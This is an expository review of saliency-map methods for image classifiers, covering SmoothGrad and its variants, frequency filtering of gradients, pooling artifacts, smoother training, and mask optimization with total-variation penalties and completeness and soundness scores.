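In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) prove an upper bound on how much a neural network's saliency map can change when one training example is replaced by another. The bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for the raw gradient multiplied by (C/σ)^p, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, C depends on the size of the network's weights, and p lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the training procedure. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee of stability.

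A second bound limits how far the smoothed map can be from the raw one. For an input with m values, the distance is at most Λσ√m, where Λ also depends on the weights. Doubling σ doubles this limit, but the actual distance may not grow as fast. In the ripple example at x = 0, the distance is about 2 whether σ is 0.02 or 0.04.

Ye and Farnia also trained two ResNet50 image classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. They repeated the comparison with networks that differed in training recipe or architecture. Similarity in the table is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, with 1 for identical pictures. Overlap is the number of pixels that rank in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number that rank in the top 500 of either. The smoothed maps used 100 noisy copies of each image and a σ of 15% of the pixel range.

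| Networks compared | Similarity, raw | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different photographs | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most of these comparisons, but the maps remained quite different. In the first row, the two networks shared roughly 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and 109 after. The smoothed maps also differed more from the raw ones as σ grew.

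Ye and Farnia call this distance from the raw map "fidelity error", and they explain in a footnote that fidelity here means faithfulness to the original map. The error does not measure how well a map describes the network's behavior. A raw gradient always has zero error, and in the ripple example SmoothGrad has an error of 2 at x = 0 even though it predicts the effect of a 0.1 step much better than the raw gradient does. Mehrpanah and colleagues' "explanation gap", the squared distance between the gradients of the network and of its surrogate, has the same limitation.

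Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that the least sensitive explanation is a constant one. If two networks rely on different features, faithful maps of them should differ. Ye and Farnia accept that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. They recommend staying close to the raw map when debugging a network's mistakes, and more stability when using networks to learn about the world, such as which parts of a retinal photograph are related to anemia. In the retinal example, the goal is to learn a fact about eyes, so differences between two networks are a kind of noise.

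### Variants

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of their gradients instead of the mean. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the gradients, so it equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. The table shows the results of these methods for the rippled line, a steeper line with the same ripple, and a line without a ripple, again with σ = 0.02.

| Quantity | Slope 1, ripple | Slope 5, ripple | Slope 1, no ripple |
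|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of absolute gradients | 1.44 | 5 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 3 | 27 | 1 |

VarGrad is the same for both rippled lines, which fits Seo and colleagues' finding that it does not depend on the gradient itself. It measures how much the gradient fluctuates, so a pixel with a strong but constant effect gets a score of zero. A high score in squared SmoothGrad can come from a strong effect, a fluctuating one or both. Ordinary SmoothGrad does poorly when researchers remove the highlighted pixels and retrain the network.

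Other variants make the map sparse. Han and colleagues propose adding an L0 penalty to SmoothGrad's misfit and suggest minimizing the total with a sparse solver. With the squared misfit above and a penalty of λ per nonzero pixel, the solution simply keeps each value of the SmoothGrad map whose absolute value is above √λ and sets the rest to zero. The penalty makes the map easier to read but adds no information about the network, and it hides any combined effect of many weak pixels.

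*NoiseGrad* (2021) adds the noise to the network's weights instead of the image, so it averages over many slightly different networks. A combined version, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the weights and the image.

Noise can also produce impossible pixel values. A pure white pixel cannot get any brighter, but Gaussian noise pushes it past the limit half the time. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with σ at 20% of the pixel range. About 12.6% of the noisy pixels fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected, so part of each map came from inputs that could not be photographs.

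Zhou and colleagues' alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ. At the recommended setting, this is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the allowed range, divided by about 2.24, so at most 2.5% of the noisy values fall outside the range. σ reaches 22% of the range for mid-gray pixels and is zero for pure black and white ones, so the neighborhood depends on the brightness of each part of the image. Zhou and colleagues report cleaner maps, but two of their four scores measure only sparseness and entropy, which can improve without the map describing the network any better.

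Researchers can also make the network itself smoother. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the raw gradient maps cleaner. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks whose units switch on gradually instead of abruptly. On a small ImageNet subset, this reduced their measure of fine detail in the raw gradient map from 0.390 to 0.202, while SmoothGrad on the ordinary network gave 0.286. The map is the exact gradient of the smoother network, but it explains the original network no better than SmoothGrad does unless the two networks compute nearly the same function.

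## Whether the fine grain in gradients is noise or signal

Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the scattered pixels in a gradient map were noise or part of how the network classifies, and two research groups have since given opposite answers. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace most of the grain to the layers that shrink the image, and filter it out. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace it to sharp changes in the function the network computes, and warn that a smoothed map describes a different function.

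### Checkerboards from pooling and striding

Most image classifiers reduce the resolution of their input in several steps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, often 2 by 2. A strided convolution applies its filter only at every second position. Both leave a grid pattern in the gradient. In a 2 by 2 max-pooling block, the largest value gets the whole derivative and the other three get zero, whereas average-pooling would pass a quarter of the derivative to each.

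Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example small enough to check by hand. A 2-by-2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16-by-16 image in steps of two, and the output is the sum of its results. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient is −1 at one pixel in every 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three, which makes a regular pattern of dots. If the filter moved in steps of one, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights once, and the gradient there would be their sum, 2.

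Muzellec and colleagues looked for this effect in two real classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They followed the gradient backwards through each network and measured how its power was spread over spatial frequencies at each layer. In ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at the downsampling layers and stayed roughly stable in between. An untrained ResNet50 had almost the same profile, so training did not create the pattern. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling removed much of the high-frequency power, but not all. In VGG16, moving the pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also reduced it.

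This is good evidence that the architecture produces the grid, but it doesn't make the grid an error. In the small example, raising a pixel with gradient −1 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. Averaging the map over each block would give every pixel a score of 0.5. Either map gives the correct increase of 0.2 when all four pixels in a block are raised by 0.1, but the averaged map gives the wrong size and sign for the single pixel. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case, a 1-by-1 filter with a stride of two, which uses only one in four of its input values. ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such filters. The zeros in such a filter's gradient correctly mark the values it doesn't use.

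Downsampling can also make a fine pattern indistinguishable from a flat surface, an effect engineers call aliasing. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second pixel leaves only ones or only zeros, depending on where the count starts. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) shows the grid that aliasing produces on a zebra's fur. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that a trained image classifier could in principle have learned filters that prevent aliasing, but that aliasing still occurred in its intermediate layers. Such a network responds to some pixel-sized patterns as if they were large shapes, and a map without fine grain would hide that.

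### A filter tuned to a score

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, splits the gradient into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, deletes those above a cut-off and transforms the rest back into a map. To choose the cut-off, they tried values from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down to almost 0. For each combination of network and saliency method, they kept the value with the best average score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs.

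The score is the insertion average minus the deletion average. The deletion test replaces pixels with a fixed value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and averages the probability the network gives the label as they are removed. A low average means the highest-ranked pixels were ones the network needed. The insertion test starts from an empty image and puts the pixels back in the same order, so a high average is good. In one run, the raw gradient averaged 0.316 on insertion and 0.127 on deletion, for a score of 0.189.

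The table shows the scores for ResNet50 on another 1,280 photographs.

| Map | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |

RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and records the network's output for each, was the best method overall. It scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad. Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, a network that splits the image into patches and has no max-pooling. It raised the raw gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10, which fits the claim that pooling is a major source of the grain, but it still raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.11 to 0.17.

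Part of the gain comes from the way Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off. Leaving the gradient unfiltered was one of the options, so the filter could not lower the average score on the first set of photographs. Testing on new photographs guards against overfitting the cut-off to the first set, but not to the score itself. They also used a second score, μFidelity, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls more when the map gives those pixels higher values. Filtering barely changed it (0.40 to 0.39 for the raw gradient, 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad), and the cut-off that maximized one score did not always maximize the other. The best cut-off also varied between saliency methods on the same network. If the filter separated the network's noise from its signal, the best cut-off should depend less on the choice of score.

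Another limitation of FORGrad, according to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), is that it uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. If a network relies on the veins of a leaf in one photograph and on a field of snow in another, FORGrad removes the same frequencies from both maps.

The score also ranks some methods oddly. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the network's weights are random, gets 0.31 without filtering, far above the raw gradient and level with Grad-CAM. VarGrad assigns zero to any pixel with a strong but constant effect, yet it ranks near the top. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of a fixed value, SmoothGrad's gain from filtering shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. The raw gradient's gain in that version came entirely from insertion, which rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while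 deletion got slightly worse. If the grain were only noise, removing it should have made the map better at finding pixels the network needs, and deletion should have improved too.

### Random maps as a control

Muzellec and colleagues checked whether their score simply favors smooth maps. They generated 1,000 maps with a soft blob at a random place, and made 1,000 more by scattering the blob's pixels over the image. Neither contains any information about the network, so both are null explanations.

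| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

The blobs scored lower than the scattered pixels, so smoothness alone is not enough for a high score. The scattered pixels did much better on μFidelity, which Muzellec and colleagues use to explain why filtering did not improve that metric. But randomly placed blobs are a weak test of smoothness. It could still help a map that already points to roughly the right area, because insertion then restores a recognizable patch of the object instead of isolated dots. On deletion, randomly scattered pixels get 0.138, almost as good as the raw gradient's 0.127, so the test barely distinguishes a real gradient from a map with no information.

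### Predicting the network's output

Another of their experiments needs no ranking of pixels. A gradient predicts how the output f will change when the image changes by a small amount ε:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Muzellec and colleagues measured the error of this prediction with the full gradient and with filtered gradients, using cut-offs as low as 5. They also tested null gradients made of zeros, uniform noise or the real gradient's values in shuffled order. The filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the full one, and the null gradients did clearly worse. For two other networks, they also tested randomly placed blobs, which had at least twice the error of the most filtered gradient. They concluded that the high frequencies are noise and carry no information.

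I̶n this test, however, the answer depends on the changes that ε includes.

The product ε · ∇f pairs each frequency in the change ε with the same frequency in the gradient, so the fine part of the gradient matters only if the change also has a fine part. In the 16-by-16 example, brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 12.8, exactly as both the raw map and the averaged map predict. Brightening only the 64 pixels with gradient −1 by the same amount lowers the output by 6.4, but the averaged map predicts a rise of 3.2. A filtered gradient can therefore describe the effect of broad changes in light or color very well and still be wrong about fine texture.

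### Sharp bends in the function

Most image classifiers use the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z and so has a kink at zero. A network with many ReLUs computes a function full of sharp bends. Mehrpanah and colleagues link these bends to the grain in gradient maps. The function's frequency is how fast its output varies as a pixel's value changes, like the ripple in x + 0.01 · sin(200x). The map's spatial frequency is how fast the map varies from one pixel to the next. They prove that, for images in which neighboring pixels are similar, a function with more power at high frequencies has gradient maps with more power at high spatial frequencies.

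The proof treats the network as a sum of terms that measure how similar the input is to each training image. A simplified term is exp(−|d|), where d is the difference in brightness between the two images at a pixel. Suppose the input is slightly darker than the training image at one pixel (d = −0.1) and slightly brighter at the next (d = 0.1). The derivative jumps from 0.90 to −0.90, which appears as grain in the map. With a smooth term such as exp(−d²/2), it would only go from 0.10 to −0.10. The experiments matter more than this argument, because it relies on a theory of very wide networks and considers a single training image, and Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution.

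They measure the grain by its expected frequency, which is the average spatial frequency of the map, weighted by power:

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

Here S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A map with half its power at 10 cycles per image and half at 50 has an expected frequency of 30. The explanation gap compares the network f with the surrogate f̃ that a smoothed map implicitly describes:

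G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The surrogate usually can't be written down, so they use a stand-in, the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the raw gradient and the smoothed map. The table gives both quantities, multiplied by 10,000, for two small networks trained on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. One network uses ReLU units and the other uses units that switch on gradually.

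| Map | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, gradual units | Gap, gradual units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 | .000 | .202 | .000 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .104 | .196 | .005 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .097 | .177 | .025 |
| Integrated gradients | .396 | .007 | .205 | .003 |

The zeros in the first row are true by definition, so they can't show that the raw gradient is the most faithful map, just as a tuned score can't show that a filtered map is. Another weakness of the stand-in is that a map moved from the bird to the sky would have a gap of zero, because shifting a map doesn't change its expected frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this property as an advantage. Integrated gradients has a gap of only .007, even though it averages the gradient over a whole path of images, starting from a blank one.

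The experiments support the link between kinks and grain. Across three datasets, one of them at two image sizes, expected frequency rose with the sharpness of the units, with ten random starts for each dataset. When training ran until it levelled off, the smoother networks also reached lower accuracy. The networks may need fine detail to classify well, but smoother units are also harder to train from a random start, which could explain the same result.

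Other measurements fit the theory less well. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, ReLU units gave a lower expected frequency than GELU units, which are smooth (.239 against .248), though the theory predicts a higher one. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations, made the grain considerably stronger, so kinks cannot be the only cause. The effect of smoothing also depends on the network. For a ResNet50 trained on the full ImageNet, SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency only from .263 to .247.

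The pattern that Muzellec and colleagues filter out as an artifact of pooling is, at least in part, the sharpness that Mehrpanah and colleagues want to keep. Max-pooling contains the same kink as a ReLU, because the larger of two numbers, max(a, b), equals b + max(0, a − b). When two pixels in a block are nearly equal, a tiny change in brightness can switch the whole derivative from one to the other.

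### Why gradients exaggerate fast changes

Even the raw gradient favors some frequencies over others. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, a companion paper by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), shows that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, while randomly altering the input and averaging the results suppresses them. Frequency here is the first kind, measured along a pixel's value. The derivative of sin(kx) is k · cos(kx), so a wave that oscillates ten times as fast gets ten times the gradient. As with the ripple, averaging over noise then shrinks the fastest waves most. Together, the two steps let through a band of frequencies around k = 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and weaken those above and below it.

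Suppose the output depends on pixel A through 0.01 · sin(200x) and on pixel B through 0.01 · sin(20x), where x is the pixel's value. Either pixel can move the output by at most 0.01 from its middle value. The table shows the output's gradient with respect to each pixel at x = 0.

| Noise level σ | Pixel A, fast wave | Pixel B, slow wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.002 | 1.85 | 0.20 |
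| 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.18 |

The raw gradient gives pixel A ten times the score of pixel B, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.02 scores B far above A. Both are correct derivatives, the first of the network and the second of a blurred version of it, but neither shows that the two pixels have the same range of influence. The companion paper proves that such reversals can happen when SmoothGrad uses squared gradients. It proposes SpectralLens, which averages the squared gradients over many noise levels so that the map does not depend on a single band.

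This weakens the case for judging faithfulness against the raw gradient. The fine grain reflects real slopes of the function, but its magnitude in the map greatly overstates how much fast variation contributes to the output. As with the choice of σ in SmoothGrad, whether to keep the grain depends on the size of the input change the reader cares about. For large changes, a filtered map can be enough if tests show that it predicts their effects.

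### Taking the grid out of the network

Herdt and colleagues tested more directly whether a classifier needs its grid. They used saliency maps from hidden layers, where the checkerboard is especially strong. In each network, they kept the first strided convolution and replaced each of the others with two ordinary convolutions and a smoother kind of downsampling between them. They trained the new layers to reproduce the outputs of the old ones and left the rest of the network unchanged.

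ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, while the total variation of its gradient maps fell by 8.2%. A network can therefore classify almost as well with less of the checkerboard, but the original network may still have used it. With DeepLIFT, a method that traces the difference from a reference image back through the network, the new networks had 2.1% higher insertion scores but 11.8% higher deletion scores, which is worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that striding makes some pixels count more than others in the original network, so it relies on fewer of them, while the new one uses its pixels more evenly. If so, the checkerboard was an accurate part of the original network's map.

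They also tried a shortcut that leaves the network unchanged. Whenever the gradient passed back through a strided layer, they averaged it over four copies shifted by up to one pixel in each direction. This lowered the total variation of ResNet34's gradient maps by 18.7%, more than the new layers did. To see what network would have such gradients naturally, they built the same averaging into the forward pass. ResNet34's accuracy fell from 73.29% to 53.25%, and ResNet50's from 76.15% to 73.00%. This tested the surrogate behind a smoothed map, and for ResNet34 the surrogate was a much worse classifier than the network the map was supposed to explain.

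### Training a smoother network

Instead of smoothing the explanation, researchers can train a network whose raw gradients are smooth to begin with. The gradual units in Mehrpanah and colleagues' table are softplus units, which compute

(1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

and approach the ReLU as β grows. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. With β = 0.9, the value in the table, the softplus slope is 0.29 at z = −1 and 0.71 at z = 1. The softplus network's raw gradient is already so smooth that adding SmoothGrad makes little difference.

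*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives why such units help. For a network with a single unit H and weights w, the gradient at two images x and x′ can differ by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ is the unit's curvature. For softplus the curvature is at most β/4, or 0.225 here. A ReLU has no such limit, since its slope changes all at once.

To keep the networks comparable, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60% accuracy, which the table doesn't show. An ordinary ResNet18 in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reached 96.3% on the same ten classes. We therefore don't know whether a softplus network can match a strong classifier's accuracy and keep its clean gradients. Adding noise to the training images gave Smilkov and colleagues cleaner maps, but it had a negligible effect on the high frequencies in Mehrpanah and colleagues' networks.

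Adversarial training is a stronger intervention. At each step, the program searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. The network learns to ignore many tiny changes, so its gradients become sparser. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* adds a smoothing block after the network's first stage. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated raw gradient maps from ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with the smoothing block. The images were clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. The students scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it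 made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Rating, enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating, trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from adversarial training. The smoothing block itself did not lower accuracy on the first two datasets, and lowered it by about four points on Imagenette. But adversarial training also makes the networks much more resistant to attack. Either form of it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the networks from 4.8% to about 54%.

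To test faithfulness, the study removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, replaced them with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels and measured how far performance fell. On Imagenette, the raw gradient scored 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.19 for the smoothed one, where higher is better. But the two maps explain different networks, so the difference may come from how easily each network fails when pixels are missing. On the same test, integrated gradients scored lower with the smoothing block than with adversarial training alone on two of the three datasets.

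The smoothed networks' maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But when the study measured how much a map changed relative to the change in the network's output scores, the ordinary network had the most stable maps on all three datasets, with both saliency methods. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable, and the smoothing block recovered only part of the loss.

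Asked to pick the most comprehensible of the three, 58% of the students chose the network with the smoothing block and 15% the ordinary one. One reason they gave was that the map "better matches the object", which is a judgment of plausibility. They didn't have to predict what a network would do or spot its mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether they understood the smoothed networks any better. They also trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on the two datasets the pictures came from. Trusting it least might have been reasonable if they were worried about attacks, but the question was about the classification in front of them.

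## Total-variation and area penalties on masks

A gradient map exists before anyone smooths it. A mask is the outcome of a search, so its penalties determine which masks the search can find. Fong and Vedaldi lay a coarse grid over the image and give each cell a value m between 0, which deletes that part of the image, and 1, which keeps it. Their program makes this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|³ + f(masked image)

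The first term is the L1 penalty, which here is the deleted area. The second is total variation, with the differences between neighboring cells cubed. The third is the probability the network still gives the class. The program computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the mask, changes the mask slightly to lower the sum, and repeats this 300 times.

For GoogLeNet, the grid has 28 by 28 cells, λ₁ is 0.0001 and λ₂ is 0.01. Suppose a mask deletes 25 cells completely. The area penalty is 0.0025 wherever the cells lie. If they form a 5-by-5 block, 20 pairs of neighbors differ and the TV penalty is 0.20. If no two of them touch, 100 pairs differ and the TV penalty is 1.00. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so deleting the scattered cells can never lower the objective, while deleting the block lowers it if the probability falls by more than 0.2025. Cubing the differences, like squaring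 them, penalizes soft edges less than sharp ones. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed on very small objects and blamed the two penalties.

The search can also run the other way and look for the smallest region that preserves the class. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call this the smallest sufficient region, and the one whose removal prevents a confident classification the smallest destroying region. The two can differ a lot. In a photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, but destroying the prediction meant removing a much larger area. Dabkowski and Gal want a mask M that does both jobs, so they minimize

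λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · average(M) − log f(kept part) + λ₃ · f(rest)^λ₄

with TV(M) = Σ(Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ(Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)².

They argue that searching for a new mask for each image overfits the mask to that image, and that the large TV penalty needed to prevent this makes masks blurry and imprecise. They instead trained a second network on 250,000 images to produce a mask in one pass. At first this network masked the dominant object whichever label it was given, so they gave it a false label 30% of the time and penalized any area it then marked.

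### How a mask can carry its own signal

A deleted region must be filled with something. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant color, random noise and a strong blur, but Dabkowski and Gal point out that every filling adds evidence of its own. A plain green patch may resemble grass and raise the network's probability for "giraffe". Blur adds less evidence, but it leaves much of a seashore or a mountain recognizable. Dabkowski and Gal therefore switch at random between a blurred copy of the image and a random color with noise, so that the mask cannot adapt to one filling.

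The shape of the mask can also influence the network, as it did when the network classified a masked bird as a frog. If we paint a gray 7 on a blank white square, a digit classifier may classify it as a 7. A 224-by-224 mask contains 50,176 yes-or-no choices, and ten such choices are enough to single out one of 1,000 labels.

Masks with intermediate values can do this almost invisibly. With a black filling, a mask value of 0.99 turns a brightness of 200 into 198, so the mask can darken every pixel by a small chosen amount. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the network from recognizing the cat.

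A TV penalty penalizes strong patterns heavily, but its effect on faint ones depends on the formula. With Fong and Vedaldi's weights, the penalty for a checkerboard of zeros and ones over the whole grid is about 15. For a checkerboard of 1 and 0.99 it is only 0.000015, because the formula cubes each difference of 0.01. With absolute differences it would be 0.15. Their method therefore needs other protection against faint patterns. It gets some from the coarse grid, which the program enlarges eightfold and blurs, and from small random shifts at every step.

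### Completeness and soundness

These methods were meant to prevent artifacts, but a pattern that looks like an artifact to a person may matter to the network. Gupta and colleagues therefore sought a justification for TV that does not depend on how masks look. They borrowed completeness and soundness from the study of logical proofs and turned them into scores.

Let f be the probability the network gives a label on the full image. To score a map for that label, Gupta and colleagues show the network only the highest-ranked pixels, with the rest gray, and record the label's probability. They repeat this for every number of visible pixels, from one to all of them, and call the average A. Then

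completeness = min(A/f, 1)

soundness = min(f/A, 1)

Completeness is low if the map fails to support a label to which the network assigns high probability, and soundness is low if the map makes a label look more probable than it is under the network. Small lower bounds on A and f keep labels with negligible probability from dominating the scores. Gupta and colleagues take the worst score over the labels for each image, then average over images.

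Their example is a photograph that the network labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. For each label, they made one mask with a weak TV penalty (weight 0.001) and another with a penalty ten times as strong.

| | Full image | Weak TV | Stronger TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "desk" | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Probability of "desktop computer" | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
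| Worst completeness | – | 1 | 0.97 |
| Worst soundness | – | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The weak penalty gives higher completeness, but under it the mask raises the probability of "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29, for a soundness of about 0.44 (0.13/0.29). The stronger penalty brings that probability down to 0.15, for a soundness of 0.89 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities, and lowers the probability of "desk" only slightly.

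Gupta and colleagues then tested 1,000 images from Imagenette with a ResNet50. Their method fills the hidden pixels with a random training image, so the network must predict the label despite a competing picture. It optimizes a 56-by-56 mask and enlarges it to 224 by 224. They compared it with earlier methods, including iGOS++, a mask search guided by integrated gradients, and the masking network from *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020). The last two rows are null explanations, which don't depend on the network.

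| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' default | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Default with weaker TV | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Default without upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Default with gray filling | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times image | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
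| Bump at the image's center | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random values | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Weakening the TV penalty lowered soundness by 0.19 and raised completeness by only 0.03. Removing the upsampling had a similar effect. These results support using both TV and upsampling, and they don't depend on anyone judging how the masks looked. Other scores would have led to the opposite choice. On the insertion test, for example, the default scored 0.74 and the version with weaker TV scored 0.80. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is the only score that strongly favors TV and upsampling.

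They describe the cost in completeness as slight, but it was larger in their experiments on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-18:

| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| No TV, no upsampling | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Upsampling only | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| TV only | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Here the two devices together cut completeness by more than a quarter. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the strongest TV penalty raised soundness from 0.28 to 0.75 and lowered completeness from 0.80 to 0.55. Both experiments set a higher floor for soundness than the Imagenette test, set no floor for completeness, and scored only the two most probable labels, so their numbers are not comparable with those in the first table. They do show that the amount of completeness lost in gaining soundness depends on the dataset.

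### Why restricting the search helps

Gupta and colleagues also prove that TV can help with a simple non-image classifier. The classifier multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the products and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. A mask keeps some of the products and hides the rest. If it can keep any of them, it can support the wrong answer by keeping only those that count toward it.

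Gupta and colleagues allow only masks that keep one unbroken run of products, so the mask's TV is at most 2. The input and the weights each have length 1, no single coordinate is very large, and γ is the margin, the smallest amount by which the total lies on the correct side of zero. Their Theorem 5.1 says that after a random shuffling of the coordinates:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, some run of length L₁ supports the correct answer, where L₁ is of the order of log(1/δ)/γ².
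2. With probability at least 1 − δ, no run of length L₂ supports the wrong answer, where L₂ is of the order of log(d/δ)/γ².

Suppose there are 1,000 products, of which 600 equal +1 and 400 equal −1. The total is 200, so the answer is "yes". If any 400 products can be chosen, a search can pick all the negative ones and reach −400, which supports "no". If the products are shuffled and the 400 must be neighbors, their total averages 80, with a standard deviation of about 15. The chance that any of the 601 possible runs has a negative total is far below 1 in 1,000. Without the restriction to neighbors, there are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 400 products, and the search can easily find one with a negative total.

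The shuffling removes any relation between neighbors, so the proof cannot rely on important coordinates lying together. Any other 601 sets of 400 positions, fixed before the shuffling, would give the same protection, even if the positions were scattered. TV helps here because it leaves the search few options, and looking natural gives a mask no advantage.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because their pixels are not shuffled. Pixels that favor a wrong label can lie together, and a smooth mask can then select them. A second reason TV may help with photographs is that real evidence often lies in patches, while invented evidence often needs fine patterns. The desk example fits this, since the stronger penalty removed half of the support for "desktop computer" but only 7% of that for "desk". To separate the two explanations, a researcher could penalize differences between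 randomly paired pixels. This would restrict the search as TV does, but the masks would look ragged.

### What a high soundness score leaves open

In the Imagenette table, the random map has a soundness of 0.69, higher than the default method scores with weaker TV (0.65) or without upsampling (0.58). A random map does little to support any label, so it rarely supports a wrong one. The default method's soundness of 0.84 is best compared with 0.69 rather than zero, and only alongside completeness, where the random map scores 0.38.

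The bump at the center is a harder control to beat, because it matches or exceeds iGOS++ and Fong and Vedaldi's method on both scores without using the network. Gupta and colleagues suspected that it did well because photographers tend to center the object. When they repeated the test on crops from the corners of the images, the bump's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and its soundness from 0.71 to 0.54. Their own method kept a soundness of 0.84, with a completeness of 0.76.

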